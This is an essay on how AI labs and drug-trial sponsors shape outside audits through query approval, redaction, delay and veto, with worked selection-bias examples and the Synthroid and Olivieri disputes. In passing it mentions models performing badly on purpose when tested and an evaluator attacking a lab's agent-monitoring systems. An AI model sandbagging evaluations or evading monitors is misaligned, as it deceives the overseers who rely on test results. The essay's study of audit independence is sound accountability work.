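# When the audited company approves the audit: control over queries and publication in funded research and AI evaluation

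## What does it mean for an audited company to approve the audit's questions?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or the company that builds it, by someone outside that company. Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a new language model is safe to release and proposes ten tests. The company approves seven. It rejects one because it would expose users' conversations, another because it would require access to a system that the security team keeps closed to outsiders, and a third because the engineers needed to set it up are busy with the launch. The evaluator runs the seven tests carefully and reports finding no serious problem.

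Nothing in that report is false, but a reader will probably take it as an assessment of the whole model, when it covers only what seven tests could measure. How much this matters depends on what the other three tests would have shown, which the evaluator does not know and quite possibly the company doesn't either.

Query approval is the audited company's power to allow, change or refuse an evaluator's query before anyone answers it. The audited company, or auditee, is usually called a lab when it develops AI models. The evaluator is the outside person or body that tests the system or assesses the lab's practices. A query is anything the evaluator asks to do or see, such as a test, a piece of code, a data request, an interview or a document. The customers, investors, insurers and officials who read the report and act on it usually take no part in this process.

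### Why outsiders need permission

Anyone can test a public chatbot. Such tests are useful, but they cover only what the lab has chosen to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect that outsiders will learn less from them over time. Labs may keep some dangerous systems for their own staff or selected customers. They may also publish less about their safeguards, so that criminals cannot use the details to get around them. Models may come to perform badly on purpose when tested. And people with only public material can rarely tell whether the lab softened or withheld a bad result.

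An evaluator needs access to the model, the logs of what it has done and its training data, all of which are on the lab's machines. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this gives labs a large degree of control over what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The law does little to change this so far. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, but at present an audit typically happens because a lab has volunteered or has hired the evaluator. One-off contracts set the terms, and, as Brundage and colleagues note, the public rarely gets to read them.

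Writing an audit's questions gives an evaluator little power if someone else decides which of them will run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It separated authority over an evaluation's design (what to test and how to score it) from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. It judged independence by such things as whether evaluators could choose targets without a provider's approval and publish without restriction. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The study identifies the right problem, though twelve projects is a small sample and the providers include cloud companies as well as labs. The result is also partly built into the definition of independence, since an evaluator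 on borrowed machines can hardly count as free to carry on without the lender.

### Five points of control

A lab can steer an audit by choosing the auditor, setting the scope, approving each query, clearing results for release, and approving publication. These steps happen in roughly that order, and a lab that controls an early one has less need to control the later ones. For example, if a lab keeps its weakest system out of scope, the audit will produce no findings about that system for the lab to suppress.

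The choice of auditor comes before any question. In October 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, announced that it was working with the outside bodies SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and no shareholding in the company under evaluation. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself applies them. The choice of METR is not evidence of leniency, because METR later told the public how much Anthropic had removed from one of METR's reports.

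The worry is about the whole market. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations, which can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

An audit's scope limits what its questions can be about. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). If one of the companies had offered only its public chatbot, METR could have asked anything about the chatbot and received full answers, yet learned nothing about a stronger model the company was already using internally.

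In the invented case, the company can approve or refuse each query, and some software builds in this power. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a system from the nonprofit OpenMined in which a researcher remotely proposes a question, the owner of the model or data approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In a 2023 pilot, researchers asked whether the recommendation algorithm of the French video platform Dailymotion gave extra reach to highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal, including the researchers' code, and approved it. The researchers found, without seeing any private data, that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour such videos. But Dailymotion could have refused, as the owner could in every deployment of the system up to the time of the article, and then there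 would have been no finding either way.

Once the evaluator has an answer, the lab may still decide which facts the evaluator can disclose. If an evaluator learns that a lab's monitoring software misses one harmful action in five, the lab might let the evaluator report that the monitoring has gaps but withhold the figure. In the METR exercise, each company received a private report and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

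The right to approve publication gives a company control over whether a report appears, which is different from control over the release of particular facts. METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. In the agreements for the 2026 exercise, the companies kept control over the release of particular facts but gave up the right to approve the public report.

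### Review, redaction, delay and veto

"The company gets to see the report first" can describe four quite different powers.

Prepublication review lets a company read a report and comment on it, but not block it. METR sent the four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. There is a good case for this kind of review because outsiders make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. For example, a lab might point out that the evaluator tested the March version of a model and not the April one. If the lab instead asks to change "serious" to "notable", it is trying to soften the conclusion, and the evaluator can refuse.

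Redaction removes particular material from a report that is otherwise published. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

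Delaying a report can make it useless even if its text is unchanged. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit of a changing system goes out of date in some respects within days or weeks. If a lab releases a model in March and the evaluator may not publish until June, customers will already have made their decisions, and the lab can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it has since replaced the model. A week's delay to fix a security hole is easier to justify, so whether a delay is acceptable depends on its length and the reason for it.

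A veto, or prepublication approval, is a right to block a report or part of it from appearing. Unlike redaction or delay, after which a report still appears, a veto can leave no trace, because from the outside a blocked report can look just like an audit that never took place. Anthropic has given up this power over METR's embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

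Giving up a veto is a real concession, but a veto is only one of the four powers, and a contract can give a company something close to a veto under another name. In the exercise with four companies, METR let any participant withdraw for any reason at any point before approving non-public information for the report. No company could stop the report, but any of them could have left it without the public knowing.

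### Selective oversight

All of these powers can lead to selective oversight, in which findings mislead because the overseen party influenced which questions the overseers asked or which answers they published.

Influence alone does not meet the definition of selective oversight. If the three refused tests in the invented case would have gone as well as the other seven, the report gives a fair picture, though its readers can't know that. A misleading audit is not always selective either, since an evaluator can choose poor tests on their own. Selective oversight also differs from fraud, because the lab need not falsify any answers. A second evaluator who repeated the seven tests would get the same results and still not discover any gap between them and the results of all ten.

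Cautious people can remove the most informative tests from an audit without bad faith or any intention of weakening it. In the three refusals, a privacy lawyer, a security officer and an engineering manager each made an ordinary decision, of a kind their counterparts in a bank or a hospital make every week. None of them needed to know what the test would find or that the other two had refused. But private conversations, closed systems and rushed launches are also plausible places for something to go wrong. A lawyer whose job is to ask whether a disclosure could hurt the company will tend to refuse the queries that could turn up something damaging.

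The same thing can happen on the evaluator's side. Kalkar and colleagues warn that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even when nobody intends it. Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might lose them their access. METR has been unusually frank about this. It wrote that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected the design of the four-company exercise, including the silent exit, and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the rule is reasonable for any one claim, but the report as a whole will favour the companies unless flattering claims have to pass an equally strict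 test. Queries that an evaluator never sends because it expects a refusal are even harder to detect than omitted claims.

A lab may still have legitimate reasons not to answer some questions. Beers and Toner list users' privacy, the security of systems and the value of intellectual property. Anthropic adds the risk of revealing information that malicious actors could use or commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. Kalkar and colleagues accept restrictions on these grounds, provided that a company cannot use them to withhold evidence an assessment needs or to suppress the assessment's material findings.

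A lab may have a sound reason not to publish material, but that reason may not justify withholding it from everyone. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White refused to give the Commons committee the unredacted METR report, citing commercial sensitivity. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case for not publishing material does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

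## How can an audit mislead when every answer in it is true?

Suppose an evaluator proposes 100 queries, and 20 of them would reveal a problem if the lab let them run. The lab's staff know their system fairly well, so they foresee 15 of the 20 and refuse them, along with 8 harmless queries that looked dangerous. That leaves 77 queries, of which 5 reveal a problem. The evaluator accurately reports that 6.5% of the queries it ran revealed a problem, but the figure for all 100 would have been 20%.

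Now suppose the lab chooses its 23 refusals at random. On average, it will refuse 4.6 of the revealing queries and 18.4 of the harmless ones, which leaves 15.4 problems in 77 queries, or 20% again. A single draw will typically miss that figure by about two percentage points either way. The chance of randomly refusing 15 or more of the 20 revealing queries is only about one in fifty million. Random refusals make the evaluator's result less precise but don't bias it in the lab's favour.

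The bias comes from the gap between two refusal rates. The lab in the example refused 75% of the revealing queries and 10% of the harmless ones. Let p be the share of proposed queries that would reveal a problem, a the share of those that the lab refuses, and b the share of harmless queries that it refuses. The rate in the report is then

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

which equals p whenever a and b are the same. Here are some other patterns of refusal for the same 100 queries:

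| What the lab refuses | Queries run | Problems found | Rate in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 at random | 50 | 10 on average | 20% on average |
| 8 revealing, 16 harmless | 76 | 12 | 15.8% |
| 15 revealing, 8 harmless | 77 | 5 | 6.5% |
| 15 revealing, 0 harmless | 85 | 5 | 5.9% |

The number of refusals is a poor guide to how much they distort the rate. A lab that refuses half the queries on the list at random distorts it less than one that refuses fifteen well-chosen queries. In the third row, the lab is only twice as likely to refuse a revealing query as a harmless one, and the error is much smaller. That pattern seems a plausible result of ordinary caution by lawyers and security staff who are not trying to hide anything. The 75% figure is invented, and a real lab may be far worse at guessing which tests will embarrass it, especially if the tests are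 new.

A rate also isn't always what the reader needs. If one of the five remaining problems is bad enough to stop a release, the fifteen refusals don't change that decision. If the only serious problem was among the fifteen, 6.5% is even more misleading than it looks. The 20% also covers only the questions this evaluator thought of.

Such a report doesn't look suspicious, because five problems in 77 queries is exactly what a complete audit of a better system would produce. A spotless result might draw more suspicion. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) shows that someone who holds a large body of data and wants to persuade a reader with it does best by dropping observations until the rest resembles the data that a better state of affairs would naturally generate. In Gao's model, the sender has the results before choosing what to disclose, so the model fits control over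 publication more closely than control over queries. But a lab choosing queries is in nearly the same position if it has already run similar tests in-house.

### What is a clean report worth?

Many readers care more about whether a system is safe than about rates. Suppose a customer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an evaluator has a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe systems pass 30% of the time. If the system passes, how confident should the customer be that it is safe?

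The customer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of safe systems divided by the pass rate of unsafe ones. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Even odds therefore become 3.2 to 1, and the probability that the system is safe rises from 50% to 76%.

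Now suppose the lab has a secret veto that stops 75% of the tests that would fail, and the report still reads as clean, perhaps because the evaluator lists only the tests that ran. Of the unsafe systems, 30% pass honestly and the veto gives clean reports to three quarters of the other 70%, so 82.5% get a clean report. For safe systems, the figure rises from 95% to 98.75%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9875 / 0.825, or about 1.2, so a clean report should raise the customer's estimate that the system is safe only from 50% to about 54%. A customer who doesn't know about the veto will still put it at 76%.

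The veto makes published failures rarer, but they remain equally strong evidence that a system is unsafe. An unsafe system is 14 times as likely as a safe one to get a failing report, both with the veto (17.5% against 1.25%) and without it (70% against 5%). In either case, a system with a published failure is 93% likely to be unsafe. A reader of an audit that the lab had power over should therefore give its criticisms more weight than its praise.

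The veto also hurts safe labs. A customer who insists on 70% confidence would buy after a pass if the lab had no veto, but will not buy after any pass if they know it has one. A safe lab that never used its veto still loses the sale, because it cannot prove that it didn't use it. Gao finds the same pattern among senders in a favourable position, who disclose everything and still suffer from the reader's scepticism. This gives a safe lab a commercial reason to surrender its veto publicly.

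### Why doesn't silence give the lab away?

Economic theory gives a reason to expect this problem to solve itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may withhold the number but cannot lie about it. A seller with 100 apples will print that on the box, because buyers will pay more for it. Buyers can then work out that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has a reason to print the number too, and so on down. In the end buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. If a label promises "at least six" apples, they expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

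Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

It is a good argument, and it would defeat the veto in the last example if customers could see when the lab used it. If they also knew that the lab vetoes only tests that would fail, a veto would count against the lab as much as a failed test, and the lab would gain nothing by using it.

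But the argument depends on several conditions. Grossman assumes that the seller's statements are true and cost almost nothing to make or check, and that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI audit does quite well on truth, because an outsider ran the tests, but it does badly on almost all the other conditions.

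The apple buyer can see the box and so knows there is a number to ask about, but the reader of an audit sees 77 results and no sign of the other 23. Readers often don't even know whether to expect an outside test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes the safety frameworks of three leading labs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". If no evaluation of some risk appears, the lab may have blocked one or may have thought it inappropriate, so readers can't tell whether to hold the absence against the lab.

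Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no more favourable than the least favourable one shown. This is a sensible rule for reading a company's choice of benchmark results, but it still requires the buyer to know how many facts there were. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where the buyer cannot verify which facts the salesman has, which is much closer to an audit.

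A lab may also refuse for an innocent reason, such as privacy, security or a shortage of staff time, and safe labs have these worries as much as unsafe ones. Charnock and colleagues mention that labs may also worry that evaluators might uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal action. That worry is greater for a lab with something to hide, but outsiders can't tell which reason is behind a refusal.

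Refusals made for innocent reasons make it harder to identify those meant to hide a failure. In a variant of the veto example, the lab refuses 20% of all tests for reasons unrelated to the results, then vetoes 75% of the remaining tests that would fail. This time the customer sees every refusal, but not the reason for it. The system is 73% likely to be unsafe given a refusal, compared with 93% given a published failure. Refusing still hurts the lab, but less than a published failure would, so a lab that expects to fail prefers to refuse and the unravelling stops.

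The lab may also not know the answer. In the apple example, suppose that half of the sellers have never counted their apples, and that buyers cannot tell which half. An unlabelled box might then belong to someone who doesn't know how many apples it holds, in which case it holds 50 on average. If every number of apples is equally likely, buyers who reason correctly will value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have fewer than 41 will keep quiet, so a seller with ten apples will be paid for about 41.

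Like the seller who has not counted, labs often do not know what they would have to hide. When METR spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, it found several vulnerabilities that, according to Charnock and colleagues, were previously unknown, so Anthropic could not have been hiding them. A lab that does not know which queries will hurt it can only refuse more or less at random, and the first example showed that random refusals do little harm. But if readers excuse silence that comes from not knowing, a lab has less reason to look for problems.

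Even where the conditions hold, readers have to work out what missing information implies. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a disclosure game in which one player held private information and chose whether to share it. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about information that was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this accurately, and those who expected more trust withheld more. Customers who read an AI audit get very little such feedback. They may never find out that the lab refused a test, let alone what the result would have been.

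The same thing happens in ordinary markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews research on disclosure and concludes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Where nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to use them and makers of less healthy food often don't. Mandatory labels change what people buy, which suggests that shoppers hadn't already assumed the worst about unlabelled food. The review also warns that AI developers can be selective in their model cards, the documents that describe a model and its test results.

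### Can readers correct for selection?

A selected set of results can be worth as much as an unselected one, or more, although in every case so far it has been worth less. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a reader who sees a few results drawn at random with one who sees the same number, chosen by an interested party as the best of a larger batch. Depending on the kind of noise in the results, the second reader may learn less, just as much, or more.

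One of their examples is an exam. A teacher can pick a question at random, or offer two and let the student answer whichever suits them better. Choice raises the mark, but the teacher knows this and can allow for it. The value of offering a choice therefore depends on whether it makes the marks of equally able students more alike.

If luck with questions follows a bell curve, the better of two marks is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, but it also varies about 17% less than a single mark. A teacher who subtracts the 0.56 therefore gets a more precise measure of ability than a random question would give. If luck follows an exponential distribution, where most questions help a little and a few help enormously, the better mark varies about 12% more than a single mark, and the teacher learns less than from a random question. For the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these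 two, taking the better mark raises the typical mark by a fixed amount and doesn't change the spread.

I doubt that this surprising result would do much to help a lab defend query approval, given the model's own assumptions. The comparison holds the number of results fixed, but a teacher who read both answers would do better. The teacher also knows that there were two questions. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the batch size tends to harm the reader, and a reader who has not heard about the 23 refusals is about as uncertain as possible.

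Selective reporting can benefit even readers who don't suspect it, if they demand strong enough evidence. Suppose good systems score 2 on average and bad ones score 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and a regulator approves anything that scores above 2. With one random score per system, the regulator approves 50% of the good systems and 2.3% of the bad. If each lab secretly submits the better of two scores, it approves 75% of the good systems and 4.5% of the bad. With equal numbers of good and bad systems, the regulator gains from the deception even if approving a bad system does seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With a lower approval threshold, the regulator could be worse off.

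In these examples the student or the lab selects on luck. A lab that approves queries can select on what the audit is meant to measure, and the difference matters. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a researcher who wants a treatment approved and has some private information before the trial begins. An evaluator who demands strong evidence can benefit if the researcher knows which patients are healthier to begin with and gives them the treatment, provided the evaluator anticipates this. The same evaluator loses if the researcher knows where the treatment works and runs the trial there, or runs several experiments and chooses which to report.

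The choice of location is the closest match to query approval. In the model, a treatment has an even chance of working in each of two cities, Milan and Copenhagen. The researcher secretly learns the answer for one city, holds the trial there if the treatment works, and otherwise holds it in the other city. This produces the best possible result in three trials out of eight, compared with two for an honest researcher. But after seeing that result, the evaluator estimates the average effect across the two cities at only 0.67, down from 0.75 when the researcher is honest. The worst result becomes rarer but conclusive, because it can only happen if the treatment works in neither city. An evaluator who needs an estimate of at least 0.7 would have approved the treatment after the best honest result but now never approves it, so both sides would be better off if the researcher could not cheat.

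In theory, a demanding reader's distrust can make manipulation unprofitable, but people may not be that disciplined. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested a model of this kind with human players. Those acting as researchers manipulated the sample much as predicted, but those acting as evaluators departed significantly from the theory, and the researcher always gained from being able to manipulate. The experiment gives no support to the idea that readers' distrust will keep labs honest, though an abstract game is weak evidence about professional buyers and regulators, who have more at stake and more time to think.

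### The queries nobody sends

An evaluator with any experience will leave out some worthwhile questions that it expects the lab to refuse. The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator writes down every question worth asking and lets the lab decide which to refuse.

Suppose the evaluator starts with the same 100 queries but has worked with this lab before and correctly guesses which 23 it would refuse. The evaluator leaves those out and proposes the other 77, and the lab approves them all. Five reveal a problem, so the report gives the same 6.5% as before, but the evaluator can now truthfully add that the lab refused no queries. Without a count of the 23 refusals, readers can't work out how bad the full results might have been, and the lab looks more open than it did when it refused queries.

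Evaluators may avoid contentious tests for the sake of efficiency rather than out of cowardice. Suppose a test takes ten days to prepare and the lab approves one in five tests of that kind. The evaluator will work an average of fifty days for each result, compared with ten for a less contentious test that the lab always approves. An evaluator with a small staff and a deadline will choose the less contentious test, and a funder who looked at the accounts would probably approve. After a few rounds, the evaluator may leave contentious tests out of the first draft. New staff then inherit a standard list of queries without knowing what their predecessors left off it.

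The wish to be invited back adds to this. If the lab decides who gets access next year, a query that annoys it can jeopardize the evaluator's future access. Avoiding such a query is defensible, because an evaluator who keeps its access can ask many useful questions later. But the same argument will apply next year, and an evaluator who always follows it will never ask its hardest question. METR has described restraint of this kind, though over the design of an exercise and the wording of a report rather than the choice of queries.

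The same result can occur even if no evaluator holds back. If five evaluators are always blunt and five are always tactful, and labs are slightly more likely to rehire the tactful ones, most of the people doing audits will be tactful within a few years. Each of them could truthfully say that no lab had ever influenced their choice of questions.

It is hard to say how common any of this is in AI auditing, because unsent queries leave no record to count. The incentives are clear, but they push evaluators in different directions. An evaluator that wants a reputation for toughness may deliberately ask for things the lab will hate. Another may add ambitious requests that it expects the lab to refuse, so that it has something to concede in the negotiation, and the lab's refusals will then look worse than they were.

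## What has sponsor approval done to published research?

Sponsors' powers over medical research have left a long record, unlike the queries that AI evaluators never send. Drug companies often pay academic doctors to test the companies' products in randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. An ethics committee has to approve each trial's written plan, or protocol, before any patient joins, and many protocols record who may publish the results. Anyone with access to a committee's files can therefore see what powers the sponsor kept and check whether the journal article mentions them.

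### What the contracts allow

In 2006, a Danish team led by Peter Gøtzsche examined 44 protocols for industry trials from 1994–95 and another 44 from 2004. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) recount in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* that 40 of the earlier protocols and 41 of the later ones limited what the doctors running the trial could publish. In half of the earlier trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, so it could have prevented publication. In 16 of the 44, it could see the results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published reports of the earlier trials mentioned these constraints.

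Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, did the same on a larger scale. They read 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company had the right to disapprove or at least review any manuscript. The team had meant to count vetoes and rights of review separately, but the wording of the protocols was so ambiguous that they merged the two. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the companies could have blocked an article and how many could only have commented on it.

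Journal readers rarely learned of either power. The team found published articles for 240 of the 393 trials. In 177 of those, the authors did not mention the agreement, in 45 they disclosed it, and in 18 they gave the impression that the company had no such rights.

Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether a company had ever used its rights, but their figures allow a rough check on whether the agreements prevented publication. Articles appeared for 61% of the trials where the company could review or disapprove publication, and for 72% (28 of 39) of those where the protocol left the investigators free to publish. Companies blocking articles could explain this gap, but chance could easily produce it too, because the second group is small. Most of the trials in that group were also run by academics rather than companies. Across the whole sample, 60% of both the industry-run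 and the academic trials had led to a full article.

In the later Danish study, Paludan-Müller and colleagues used freedom of information requests to get documents for 42 trials that ethics committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. They found constraints on publication in 29 of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry and in one of the ten partly sponsored by it.

| What the sponsor could do | Trials out of 42 |
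|---|---|
| Read drafts before publication | 30 |
| Stop the trial early for any reason | 23 |
| Rely on a set period in which investigators could not publish | 22 |
| Delay publication | 21 |
| Comment on drafts, with investigators free to disagree | 14 |
| Comment on drafts, with investigators obliged to comply | 13 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a sponsor whose comments the investigators have to follow can in effect rewrite the report. None of the 30 trials with constraints disclosed them to patients in the consent documents. The team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the papers, so it could not publish detailed examples of the clauses it was criticising.

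A company may not need any contract clause if its own staff help write the article. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012) examined 69 trials and found that sponsors were authors on 56. The sponsor's influence was recorded as a right to approve the manuscript in only three. In Kasenda's sample, 14 of the 37 articles that suggested unrestricted publication rights had at least one industry employee as an author. Such an article may describe the contract accurately but still give a poor idea of how much say the company had.

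Universities sign these contracts, so they could in principle refuse the worst terms. Kevin Schulman of Duke University and colleagues surveyed 108 US medical schools about the agreements they had made with sponsors around the end of 2001. Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections* reports that only 1% of the agreements required that a multi-hospital trial's authors have independent access to all of its data. Most doctors could see only the results from their own site. Schulman gave the example of a doctor with 50 patients in a trial of 10,000, who could analyse those 50 correctly and still learn almost nothing about the drug. Only 17 schools said that their ethics committee routinely read the contract, although in a dispute the contract usually overrides the protocol the committee approved.

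In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked medical schools which clauses they would accept in drug trial agreements with sponsors, and 107 answered. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports that 93% of the administrators who negotiate these agreements would not let a sponsor suppress results, and 89% would not let it revise the manuscript, though 96% would let it read the manuscript for a limited time. But 80% would let the sponsor own the data, and they split almost evenly between yes, no and unsure on whether it could hold the data and release only portions to the investigators. Under that last arrangement, the investigators could publish freely, but only about the data the sponsor chose to release.

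Sixty percent of the administrators felt pressure in the market for research money, including pressure to compromise on contract language. Mello worried that companies could shop among medical schools or play them off against each other. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that AI labs will shop for a lenient auditor.

### The case for letting sponsors read first

There are good reasons for some of these restrictions. If one of a trial's forty hospitals publishes early, its small and noisy result may contradict the finding of the whole trial and confuse doctors. *Item 31a* of SPIRIT, a set of guidelines for writing trial protocols, gives the example of a heart-drug trial whose organisers required all sites to report together for this reason. The guidance accepts that such limits exist but recommends disclosing them in the protocol. A company may also want to file a patent before an article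 makes the invention public. Kasenda and colleagues think both reasons can justify delaying publication for a limited time, though a patent application "can certainly not excuse withholding it completely".

Review can also improve a report. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) is mostly a complaint about governments that block research, but it recommends giving agencies 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft. The agency may know facts that change the interpretation, and the comment period gives it time to prepare a response.

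None of this requires a veto, as one company's own terms show. *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen* (2022), the protocol for a trial in pregnant women, requires investigators to wait for the results of the whole trial before publishing those from their own site. They must show the sponsor any manuscript 60 days before submission, and the sponsor can ask for up to 60 more days to file a patent. But the sponsor may not dictate changes to the scientific content and has no right to suppress information. These terms cover early results from single sites, patents and factual errors.

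Other sponsors keep a veto over publication. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)* (2022), the protocol for a trial of a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, requires investigators to hold back any presentation until the sponsor approves it in writing. The stated purpose is to ensure that they use only accurate and verified data, and the sponsor promises to disclose the trial's results whatever they are. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (2026), the protocol for a trial of a back pain treatment, bars anyone but the sponsor from publishing without the sponsor's prior written consent. Vetoes like those of the 1990s are therefore still in use. Accuracy is a good reason to let a sponsor check the figures, but it does not explain why the sponsor should make the final decision if the investigators consider its corrections and disagree.

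### Two clauses in use

Contract studies show what sponsors could do, but the best evidence of what happens when a sponsor uses such a power is a handful of disputes that became public.

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, about a study comparing Synthroid with three competitors. Synthroid dominated its market, although doctors could prescribe other versions of the same hormone, levothyroxine. It owed much of this position to the manufacturer's claim that the other versions were not bioequivalent, meaning that the body does not absorb the drug from them in the same way. *Thyroid Storm*, a 1997 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), explains why Dong seemed a good choice. In 1986 she and colleagues had published a letter reporting that hormone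 content varied widely between products, and that two brand-name products, one of them Synthroid, were the preparations of choice.

Dong signed a long contract with Flint that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. Both expected the study to favour Synthroid. A veto looks harmless at that stage because the researcher does not expect to publish anything the sponsor will dislike.

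The study found the opposite, as Pharmacist's Letter reported in *Several levothyroxine products are bioequivalent to Synthroid* (1997). JAMA had accepted the article after extensive peer review, but Dong withdrew it when it was already at the printer, which Pharmacist's Letter had reported in 1996. Knoll, which by then owned Synthroid, continued to block publication. The article appeared in April 1997, ten years after Flint's first approach, and only after Louis Sullivan, a former US health secretary, had negotiated its release, according to Pink Sheet's *Synthroid Dong Study "Lessons Learned"* (1997). By then some of the generic products in the comparison had left the market, so the findings on those products came too late to help patients. The JAMA editorial concluded that researchers should not sign contracts that let a sponsor veto publication.

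Nancy Olivieri's case centred on a much weaker clause. Olivieri, a specialist in hereditary blood diseases at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was studying deferiprone, an experimental drug for thalassaemia. Patients with the disease need regular blood transfusions, and the drug was meant to remove the iron that these leave in the body. *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), describes how the drug company Apotex became involved in two trials.

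The contract for the first trial, signed in 1993, gave Apotex control over the communication of trial data until one year after the trial ended. University policy at the time allowed this. The contract for the second trial, signed in 1995 to continue an earlier pilot study, had no confidentiality clause. Under both contracts, Apotex could end the trial at any time.

The company and the investigators cooperated for almost three years. In early 1996, Olivieri saw signs in the patients' data that the drug was losing its effect in some of them. A loss of effect would also be a safety risk because, as CAUT explains, iron that the drug fails to remove continues to damage major organs. Apotex terminated the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed the risk, but she presented her findings anyway.

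The clause in the 1993 contract imposed a year of silence rather than a permanent veto, but a company that can end a trial whenever it likes can also choose when that year begins. A year is a long time for someone taking a drug that may have stopped working. The absence of such a clause from the 1995 contract did little to protect Olivieri. According to Relias Media, she found the problem in the study that had no confidentiality agreement, and Apotex pursued her under the agreement for the other one. A legal threat can deter a researcher even if the company would probably lose in court, particularly if the researcher's employer does not offer to help.

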